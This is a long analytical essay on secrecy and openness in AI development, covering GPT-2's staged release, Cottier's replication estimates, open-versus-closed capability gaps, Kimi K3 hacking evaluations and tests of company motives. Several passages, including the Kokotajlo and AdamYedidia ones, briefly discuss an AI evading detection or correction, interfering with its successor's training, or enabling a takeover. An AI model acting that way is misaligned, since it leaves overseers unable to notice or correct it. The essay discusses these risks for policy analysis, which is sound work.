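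The same commenter worried that companies might compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing only the best result on each task, without saying which model achieved it. ARC Evals replied that it was already publishing only the number of agents that completed each task.

Another reader shared Millidge's worry that secrecy leaves alignment researchers less informed, since many of them had apparently not expected agents like Auto-GPT so soon. But the reader still favoured keeping most rules about information hazards for now.

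### A survey of 47 people

Open Philanthropy faced a similar decision later in 2023. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior programme officer there, wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do in the real world. She expected these measurements to bring superhuman AI sooner. But she thought they would do more good than harm by convincing people that such AI was close, if it was, and by letting companies tie their precautions to measured abilities. To avoid the unilateralist's curse, she first asked other people whether she should go ahead.

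Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had spent several years working full-time to reduce existential risk from AI. She asked whether the funding programme would be positive or negative, leaving aside what else she could do with the time and money.

| Answer | Number of people |
|---|---|
| "Positive" or "Lean positive" | 25 |
| "No idea" | 4 |
| "Lean negative" | 1 |
| "Negative" | 0 |
| Did not reply | 17 |

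Cotra wanted to know whether most of the people she asked would want to stop her, and they would not, regardless of the 17 missing replies. Even if all 17 opposed the programme, 25 of the 47 would still be a narrow majority, at 53%.

But Cotra chose the 47 herself, so we can't infer from the survey what share of all AI safety researchers agreed with her. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI. One reader objected that somebody independent should have run the survey. The answers were not anonymous, Cotra had a lot of influence over grants, and she began her email by saying she wanted to launch the programme. Someone who hoped for a grant might hesitate to call the programme harmful. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, so ARC Evals could not apply for the money.

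Support was less enthusiastic than it appears in the table. When asked for their first instinct, 16 of the 30 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Habryka leaned positive, but said it depended on how the money was spent. He thought a $5 million training run to make models better at playing games would be bad, but experiments costing less than $1 million were probably good.

Soares, who had announced MIRI's secrecy rule, answered "No idea". He thought tests might give people a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for when a model turned out to be dangerous. He would have preferred hard limits on capabilities straight away. This is a serious problem for Christiano, because a warning reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

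### How much detail to release

ARC Evals was cautious at first. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in August 2023, it left out transcripts, the design of its agents and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought it should eventually release much more.

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its flaws and lets other companies use it. But a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and if the answers end up in a later model's training data, the test becomes unreliable. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that companies share such tests privately with each other, the government and outside evaluators. They could still publish a small, partly random sample with transcripts, so that the public could judge the quality of the rest.

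By September 2026 Cotra was involved in METR's investigations and wanted evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because competitors would read it. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for companies to share details privately, so their researchers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public reports, which are usually too vague for them to copy the methods. Cotra also wanted outside scientists to help set safety standards, because a catastrophe would harm them too but they would gain less than company staff from faster AI development.

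Published evidence would also let readers judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra accepts some limits on what is published. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, explained its methods but left out its prompts and code, and she still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. METR's later assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted and fell well short of that standard.

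### The dispute over Mechanize

In 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, and founded a start-up called Mechanize. It builds simulated workplaces where developers can train AI to do people's jobs, and the company aims to automate the whole economy.

One critic said that forecasters would damage trust if they used what they learned to make money by speeding up AI. In the critic's view, people talk freely to forecasters on the understanding that they won't do this. If they do, people will tell them less, and funders who worry about AI will have less reason to support them. The critic still wanted forecasting groups to employ people with varied opinions, but thought the groups should choose whom they hire more carefully.

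An Epoch employee replied that people will naturally use their knowledge for whatever they think best. The employee warned that AI safety would become an intellectual bubble if people in the field relied only on forecasters who shared their views. Others pointed out that doctors, lawyers and employees who know trade secrets accept limits on how they use what they learn.

Those limits mostly cover particular information, such as a patient's medical records. A rule that nobody may use knowledge against the interests of the person who shared it would be far broader. One participant noted that such a rule would seem to stop people who left OpenAI over safety from using their experience in ways OpenAI disliked.

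This participant also asked what information the founders had misused. The critic answered that they were recklessly accelerating AI. That answer is a complaint about the start-up's purpose and doesn't show that anyone broke a confidence.

Someone else blamed Epoch's choice of projects, such as testing how well AI can use a computer, more than its choice of staff. This is a better objection to Christiano's argument. A task that measures whether AI can do office work may also help train AI to do it, and people who are good at designing such tasks have skills that AI companies want. The downsides of measuring capabilities therefore include the skills and tools it creates, even if nobody leaks anything.

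### Training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about AGI was dangerous because it would lead to an intense race. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected the first company with AGI to keep it secret for longer, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, their competitors and a government shutdown. Meanwhile, he expected the company to use the AGI to automate its research and build something even more powerful.

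A few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations before concluding it was safe. Kokotajlo expected the arguments about AGI to be equally important but to involve more speculation and fewer calculations.

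He thought even selfish executives would tell the American president about the project. A president who first learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI that its makers wrongly believed was aligned. Some alignment failures lead an AI to stop people from noticing or correcting them, and a single such failure could be catastrophic if the AI is more capable than its makers. Even if the AI was aligned, the people who controlled it could use it to take over the government. He had once hoped to prevent this by making sure good people built AGI first, but came to think they would be tempted too.

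He had also changed his mind about rivals, and now thought they would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced. China would probably find out through spying anyway, just as Stalin found out about the Manhattan Project while it was hidden from Congress.

Kokotajlo did not want companies to publish their weights. He suggested that they promise, or that governments require them, to:

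- publish their best internal test results once their models reach a certain level
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company
- publish a "safety case", which is an argument for why the company isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission

He estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He admitted that bad actors would also learn some things sooner.

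One reader thought the measures would help rivals a lot. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would have more to learn from disclosure. Test results could point rivals towards the right research and help them raise money, and rivals could train their own models on the outputs of a better one. The reader also suggested that companies with good security might be more careful in other ways. If so, compulsory disclosure would help reckless companies at the expense of careful ones.

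Another reader replied that industry insiders and investors already know roughly what is happening, while the public can dismiss it as hype because no credible source has confirmed it. This reader also argued that an industry-wide rule might be worthwhile even if no company would choose it alone, and that it would do harm mainly if American companies spent more on safety when their American rivals were further behind. The first reader had some sympathy with this, but saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make companies' spending on safety worse.

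Kokotajlo's case depends heavily on his belief that rivals can't race much harder than they already do. Even if he is right about their effort, a rival may be working hard on the wrong thing, and a good hint could save it months.

### What a race model suggests

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a mathematical model of a race in which teams compete for a technology that gives the winner a large advantage, and can sacrifice safety to improve their chances. A team that wrongly believes it is behind may cut corners to catch up, so accurate information about its rivals' strength can make it more careful. But two teams that learn they are almost level may both cut corners to get slightly ahead.

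Emery-Xu and colleagues started from a 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which the more capable team always wins. They added luck, using a number called decisiveness to describe how reliably the more capable team wins. If decisiveness is zero, every team has the same chance of winning, regardless of effort.

In a common formula for contests, a team with capability a beats a team with capability b with probability aᵈ / (aᵈ + bᵈ), where d is the decisiveness of the contest. Suppose two teams are equally capable, and one can become 10% more capable by cutting corners.

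| Decisiveness | Chance of winning after cutting corners | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 1 | 52% | 2 percentage points |
| 10 | 72% | 22 percentage points |
| 50 | 99% | 49 percentage points |

If cutting corners also raised the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points, it would not be worth it at a decisiveness of 1, at least for a team that feared disaster as much as defeat. At a decisiveness of 10, it would be much more tempting.

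Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which capabilities were unknown, known only to the team that had them, or public. When decisiveness was low, the race was perfectly safe in all three cases. As decisiveness rose, private knowledge was the most dangerous at first, and public knowledge became the most dangerous only when decisiveness was high.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's behaviour affects the risk of an accident. If losing teams can cause a disaster too, they have more reason to be careful. But each team then bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own choices, which encourages carelessness. In the model, the second effect was larger, so the overall risk rose.

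They cautiously concluded that public knowledge of capabilities seems helpful, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and warned readers not to rely too much on any one model, including their own. Their model also covers only knowledge of how strong rivals are, so it doesn't address the objection that disclosure would show rivals how to catch up.

The case for openness may also weaken as AI advances. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, making the more capable company more likely to win. Publicity could then be most dangerous at the stage when Kokotajlo most wants it. He would presumably answer that companies are already cutting every corner they can.

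### Using only public models for research

By November 2026, people were worrying about how much more capable the companies' internal models were than their public ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was growing dangerously fast.

On the same day, Brinton proposed in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* that AI companies use only publicly released models for their own research. This would let outsiders see how fast AI was improving. Brinton thought it would also ease the AI race without costing the companies much revenue or losing America its lead over China.

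A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed a similar idea. Amodei had just proposed that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build a better one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) wanted the public to have the model for at least 90 days before companies used it that way. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before releasing it. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to get ahead during the wait.

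Patel argued that a company that doesn't trust its model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor. He compared this to deciding a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He also expected companies to release less of their best work over time, because preparing a model for the public takes a lot of effort that doesn't help research, and because a model that replaces many workers could provoke the government. He cited a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness wrote that Anthropic's own share of Claude use had risen from under 10% in the first half of 2026 to about a third.

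Patel overlooks one difference between the public and a company's staff. Some members of the public want to make weapons, and a model that a determined user can trick into helping with that might still be safe with trusted employees. His rule could then delay research for a reason that has little to do with how dangerous the research is.

AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found most of the essay convincing but doubted that 90 days of public release without trouble would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for AI research. Ordinary users don't put a model in charge of training its successor, so they may never see how it behaves when it has the chance to interfere with that training.

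A company could test a model's safety without releasing it. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed that the company first give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights. Staff could then use the model only for safety tests for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. This would avoid the risk of public misuse, but only a small group inside the company would still know what the model could do.

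## Does withholding slow the spread?

People who keep findings secret and people who resent it both assume that secrecy keeps those findings from others for a while. If rivals soon work out a finding anyway, keeping it secret gains little time and obstructs hardly anyone. In the earlier example, a company might rediscover the safety group's finding within five months. The history of language models gives some idea of how realistic that assumption is.

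### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, the model could continue a made-up news story about English-speaking unicorns for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and released a version of the model less than a tenth of the size. It withheld the larger versions, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text.

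A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that staff had played with the model during 2018, and that some had said not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. That winter the employee generated fake news in an airport about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it was. Staff also wanted to withhold the model so that researchers would get used to holding models back before any was really dangerous. They had seen Google researchers describe "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for a similar model, and wanted to shape the debate before Google released one in the usual way.

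Many researchers were unimpressed. One joked on Twitter that a slightly better score on a standard test had apparently made the model dangerous. Others thought OpenAI was exaggerating an ordinary advance to get credit, or asked what withholding the model could achieve when other groups were doing similar work. An assistant professor at New York University expected that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

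In May OpenAI said it was trying a "staged release", in which it would publish successively larger versions while watching for misuse. This could work only if other developers held back too.

| 2019 | OpenAI released | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The Grover team published its code and smaller models |
| June | | Connor Leahy announced a copy, then decided not to release it |
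| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University released a copy of the full model |
| September | | Salesforce released a model of 1.6 billion; the Grover team released its largest |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute built Grover, a model that specialised in fake news, in under two months. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The lead researcher, Rowan Zellers, thought the greatest danger was stopping researchers from studying such models and building detectors. He held back the largest version at first, but when researchers emailed him, he looked up their names on Google and then sent it to them.

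Leahy, who later ran Conjecture, was then an undergraduate in Germany. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He spent about 200 hours on his copy, using free computing power from Google that he valued at around $43,000. He announced that he would release the copy on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. Clark and some of GPT-2's developers spoke to him almost immediately and described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, but he still planned to release it.

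Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then told Leahy that GPT-2 would probably do little harm. He argued that the important question was whether developers would feel able to take their time when they later built something dangerous. This convinced Leahy immediately, and he decided he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the new norm.

His copy was poor anyway. In *Addendum*, a short note on its quality, Leahy reported that it scored 43.79 on one test of word prediction, where lower is better, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. He doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest version OpenAI had released. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and blamed differences in his set-up and hyperparameters, the settings that control training. The missing details had therefore held him back, though he believed he had found the problems and could easily fix them.

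Gokaslan and Cohen, the two Brown students who copied GPT-2, had never worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost of their copy at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reports scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings, so the Grover team had unintentionally supplied what OpenAI deliberately withheld. The students argued that because so many people could do the same, releasing the model would mainly help defenders.

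Google supplied computing power for this copy too. According to Shevlane, it did so because large models like GPT-2 were good advertising for its chips, which were for a while the easiest to train them on. Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly because Leahy's had attracted so much attention.

In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and called coordination "difficult, but possible". Several of the groups had chosen to hold back their largest models. By November, when it released the full model, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also published a detector that recognised about 95% of the model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. It accepted that determined people could replicate an unreleased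 model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its full report, explained that the pauses between versions gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits.

Shevlane calls the episode a partial success. Someone who wanted to misuse a model like the full GPT-2 had to wait about four to seven months before they could download one. The effect of the delay is less clear, because the lack of misuse may mean that OpenAI was too cautious, or that the model was too weak to be worth misusing. The protection was certainly temporary. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) puts the cost of training a model of that class at around $20.

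### Estimates from the GPT-3 period

Ben Cottier, a researcher working with the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried in 2022 to estimate how much such decisions matter. He wrote case studies of nine large language models, most of them comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. He recorded what each developer had published, questioned people who had trained such models, and estimated how things would have gone if developers had published more or less. The results are his own estimates, and he gave each a range that he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

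| What happened | Estimated effect | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters | Cut the computing cost of copying it | 8%, or $440,000 | 1% to 20%, or $68,000 to $1.6 million |
| OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters | Shortened work on EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| OpenAI withheld its training code | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
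| OpenAI withheld its training code | Delayed Meta's OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| EleutherAI lacked large datasets and code to prepare them | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Google and DeepMind learned that GPT-3 existed | Brought forward their own large models | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |

The 8% figure shows how much judgement went into these numbers. Developers usually find good hyperparameters by training many small models and looking for a pattern. One researcher experienced in this told Cottier that it might take 10% of the total computing budget. Cottier himself guessed 35%. He gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own, which produces about 16%, then halved the result because anyone copying GPT-3 could have borrowed settings from other published models. He estimated that Meta's copy, OPT-175B, had cost about $6 million in computing,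 so the saving was useful but unlikely to have decided whether Meta went ahead.

Access to training code would have saved EleutherAI's volunteers about four times as much time as it would have saved Meta, partly because most of the volunteers worked part-time, which made every delay longer, and partly because Meta had more engineers who knew how to write such code. Cottier thought the biggest obstacle to copying GPT-3 was computing power, followed by expertise. EleutherAI got its computing power free from CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its own hardware.

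Once a developer publishes one part, others can use it to replace the parts that remain secret. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, but the chip maker Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a tool for training very large models, and EleutherAI, Meta and several others built on it. A developer that withholds its code therefore gains little if a chip maker has a commercial reason to publish something similar.

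Nobody outside the companies that trained GPT-3-like models could obtain the weights until Meta began sharing OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Cottier thought this delay had little effect on the leading developers, who had trained better models in the meantime. It mostly affected people who wanted to study or adapt such a model but could not afford to train one.

### The secret that a model is possible

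In Cottier's estimates, the news that GPT-3 existed had by far the largest effect on a leading developer. EleutherAI had already made a similar argument in defending its plan to copy GPT-3, claiming that "the only secret was that it was possible" and that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published its paper.

GPT-3 used a familiar design on a much larger scale. Once the GPT-3 paper had shown that scale worked, any well-funded developer could follow. EleutherAI listed six large models from other developers as evidence. It also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them. If so, withholding weights would mainly hold back safety researchers, who needed to look inside large models before such models became truly dangerous.

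EleutherAI did not think this justified releasing everything. It said it would withhold a model with a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times larger than GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) also admitted that a group working in public chat rooms cannot screen every conversation for dangerous ideas.

EleutherAI's own experience suggests that 99% was too high. Its volunteers knew when they began in July 2020 that GPT-3 was possible. By February 2022, their largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. They still lacked the computing power, code and experience to make full use of what they knew.

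The argument works better for Google and DeepMind, which had plenty of all three. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than expected from the trend in computing, so it probably changed some plans. One researcher thought it had pushed other companies towards large models about a year sooner. But Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, said that his new colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 only added "an organizational push". Cottier's range of one to 18 months reflects this disagreement.

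If EleutherAI is even partly right, an AI company's most useful secret is that its model works. The company can hide how it built the model, but it can't launch and sell it without revealing that secret to rivals. A small research group with nothing to sell could keep such a secret for much longer.

### Closed models and open copies

Secrecy can also provoke people to replicate the withheld model. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem "something magical, something scary", and that this made it much cooler to replicate. Cottier found a more serious motive after GPT-3. EleutherAI, Meta's OPT team and BigScience, an international project that built the open model BLOOM with French public money, all wanted to give researchers the access that companies had denied them. Meta's team complained that restricted access was holding back work on problems such as bias and toxic language.

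Withholding GPT-3 still slowed its spread, because publishing the weights in 2020 would have given everyone a model like it two years earlier. But the reaction produced resources that outlasted the dispute, including the Pile, a large collection of training text that EleutherAI published. Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. A company that withholds one model may therefore help create a group that makes the next one easier to copy.

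Cottier forecast, with 70% confidence, that the top three developers would be more closed in every later year than in 2022. He has been right so far. The companies in his case studies had nearly always published their models' architecture and hyperparameters, but OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4 in 2023. According to data Epoch AI published in May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were available only through the companies' own services. OpenAI and Google also offered weaker models with open weights.

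Cottier was equally confident that some developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately spread what it had, and he suggested Meta. In April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model without open weights, but by then Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were publishing the weights of their models. Cottier also thought openness would probably decline a great deal after about five years, around late 2027.

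### How far behind open models are

Researchers now regularly measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months. This standard was generous because the open model had to come out ahead in only 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

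Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also test models. The table compares their results with those in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its own findings.

| Tester and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
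| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The trend is unclear. Epoch AI found that the general gap had widened slightly, while AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was six to ten months for earlier open models, had narrowed. The public figures may be too low. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. That analysis may overstate the gap, because people who use private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes introduce faults.

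An idea can spread much faster than the ability to use it well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, the first strong open model of this kind. But on the tests in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models had not matched OpenAI's advance after 11 months.

Secrecy can't be responsible for the whole gap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open developer is six months behind Anthropic and would still be four months behind if it could read all of Anthropic's notes. Secrecy would then account for two of the six months.

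These measurements start from a model's public release, so they leave out the time companies keep a new capability to themselves, which Kokotajlo guesses is months. The leading companies also keep secrets from each other. If that slows all of them down, a comparison between leaders and followers won't show it.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. American officials had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see). It also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the previous month, in a broader comparison.

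Moonshot AI acknowledged in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model still trailed the strongest American ones overall. The gap was much larger in tests of hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models were given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

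K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. But anyone can now download and modify K3, which is one reason Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the model as a shock to the existing political debate about open weights.

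In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say they think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and office tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, but that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. K3 is therefore good evidence that American companies' secrecy about training did not stop useful abilities from spreading within months. It is weaker evidence about the most dangerous abilities, where the companies kept a clear lead.

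### Routes that secrecy leaves open

K3 doesn't show how Moonshot caught up. Rivals can learn from published research, but a company that stops publishing withholds only its own discoveries. Even then, rivals can train on its model's outputs, hire its developers, steal the model or make the same discoveries themselves.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder suggests that the weakness of Moonshot's K3 at hacking fits the accusation. Anthropic's safeguards block many answers about hacking, which could have left a copier with fewer examples to learn from. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. The investment firm Sequoia Capital thinks that distillation helps Chinese developers with the last and most expensive part of catching up, but that they also have excellent researchers and strong models of their own.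 Hiding papers, code and weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the answers that a company sells to its customers.

Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed. Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Clark both now work at Anthropic. Cottier could not separate the effect of such inside knowledge from that of publication. Conjecture's short lists of people who may know a secret would limit this spread, but a large company needs hundreds of people to train a model.

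Theft could remove the delay altogether, since a thief who takes the weights has the finished model. Cottier found no confirmed theft of a language model by 2022, only an exercise in which Microsoft's own security testers stole a model by tricking staff with fake messages. Victims may have kept quiet, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance. Secrecy about research offers little protection against theft, and a company would do better to improve its computer security.

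Independent discovery is the hardest route to block because nobody has to leak anything. Google's work on long, realistic text before GPT-2 and the separate discoveries of chain of thought are examples. Leading developers start from the same published research and look for many of the same improvements, so they will often find them at about the same time.

### How much delay secrecy buys

The estimates below draw on the GPT-2 episode, Cottier's ranges and the recent gaps. They are rough, especially where they apply figures from 2022 to today's companies.

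| Knowledge withheld | Delay for a well-funded rival | Delay for a small group or a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that something is possible | Perhaps six months, if nobody reveals it | Short, unless they have the means to act on it |
| Ideas and algorithms | A few months once a product shows they work | Longer, mainly for lack of computing power |
| Hyperparameters and other implementation details | Days or weeks, and some extra computing cost | Weeks, or a failed attempt like Leahy's |
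| Training code | One to six weeks | One to six months |
| Training data | Probably a few weeks | One to ten weeks |
| Weights | Almost none on its next model | About four to eight months, until a similar open model appears |
| Test results and safety findings | Unknown | Unknown |

A developer can't add these delays together, because a rival can collect data while its engineers write code. The figures for weights also hold only if somebody keeps publishing strong open models. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai stopped, the delay could return to two years, which is how long outsiders waited for a copy of GPT-3.

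Secrecy does the least to slow the large companies that worry people like Soares and Leake. It does more to hinder someone who wants to misuse a model but can't train one, so fear of misuse is a better reason to withhold weights than fear of a race. Secrecy also delays academics and independent safety researchers, who can't train a large model either.

Safety findings may stay hidden longer than advances in capability. When a company launches a more capable model, its rivals can see what it does and try to match it. They can't see unpublished warning signs or methods for detecting deception this way, so they may not know there is anything to look for.

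## Can safety motives be told from commercial ones?

Commercial and safety motives usually lead companies to hide the same things, because anything that would help a rival build a stronger model would also speed up AI as a whole. Even a secret that delays rivals by only a few weeks can be worth keeping, both for a company that wants to stay ahead and for one that fears a race.

A company's behaviour is evidence of a motive only if that motive makes the behaviour more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious company would hide a new training method 95% of the time and a purely commercial one 90% of the time. If you start with even odds, learning that a company hid its method should raise your estimate that it is cautious from 50% to only 51%. Suppose also that a cautious company would delay a profitable product over a safety worry 30% of the time, and a commercial one 5% of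 the time. Learning of such a delay should raise your estimate from 50% to 86%.

### Five tests of motive

Outsiders can look for behaviour of the more informative kind by asking five questions.

| Test | Sign of caution | Sign of self-interest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice: does the company give up an advantage? | It loses money, customers or recruits | It withholds only what would help rivals | A small loss now may buy a good reputation |
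| Comparison: do companies without safety motives do the same? | They share what this company withholds | They withhold the same things | A company can do the usual thing for an unusual reason |
| Trusted outsiders: does anyone independent see the information? | People who can check it but won't compete see it | Nobody outside sees it | The outsiders may depend on the company for access |
| Embarrassment: would the information make the company look bad? | It publishes the information anyway | It hides things that no rival could use | Some findings are both embarrassing and dangerous |
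| Constancy: does the stated reason stay the same? | The company gives the same reason in private and in public | The reason changes with the audience or the market | People can honestly change their minds |

A company can have both safety and commercial reasons for withholding information, so it often makes more sense to ask whether either motive alone would have led to the same decision. Publishing can also serve a company's commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, published its training software and sells the chips it runs on, so a decision to publish needs the same scrutiny as a decision to withhold.

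### Secrecy at DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's reported publication rules are a good example of commercial secrecy. The *Financial Times* story of April 2025 about six-month delays to "strategic" papers also said that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Google researchers published the transformer, a network design, in 2017, and nearly every language model since has used it, including those of Google's competitors. A person close to DeepMind defended the changes as a benefit to researchers, who had been frustrated to spend time on papers that the company then rejected for strategic or competitive reasons.

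None of these reported reasons was about danger. DeepMind's reluctance to publish papers that made Gemini look bad also fails the embarrassment test, since a rival learns little from hearing that Gemini is worse than another model. An employee said the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. The person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers on security flaws, and said it gives the other company time to fix them first. The sources were anonymous and some had left DeepMind, but as described, the policy favours the company's own interests.

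Meta is a better comparison than DeepMind, because Hassabis has suggested that safety might one day require an end to open publication. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is among the most dismissive in the field of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. He says Meta also became more restrictive about what its researchers could publish. The Information reported in October 2025 that the company had added another review before its fundamental research laboratory could release papers, and that LeCun had considered resigning partly because of it.

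LeCun now competes with Meta for researchers, so he has some reason to make Meta look unattractive. But his account fits what outsiders can see, including Meta's large fall in the transparency index and its decision not to release the weights of Muse Spark.

If Meta restricts publication without fearing a catastrophe, fear isn't needed to explain why Anthropic or OpenAI does it. This weakens a company's claim to be acting out of caution when all it has done is hide its methods. It equally weakens LeCun's charge that companies use talk of danger as a cover for secrecy, because Meta evidently restricts publication without such talk.

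### OpenAI's reasons from 2016 to GPT-4

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015 and said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, in an email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, who was funding the project, about an article on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to react. Sutskever wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

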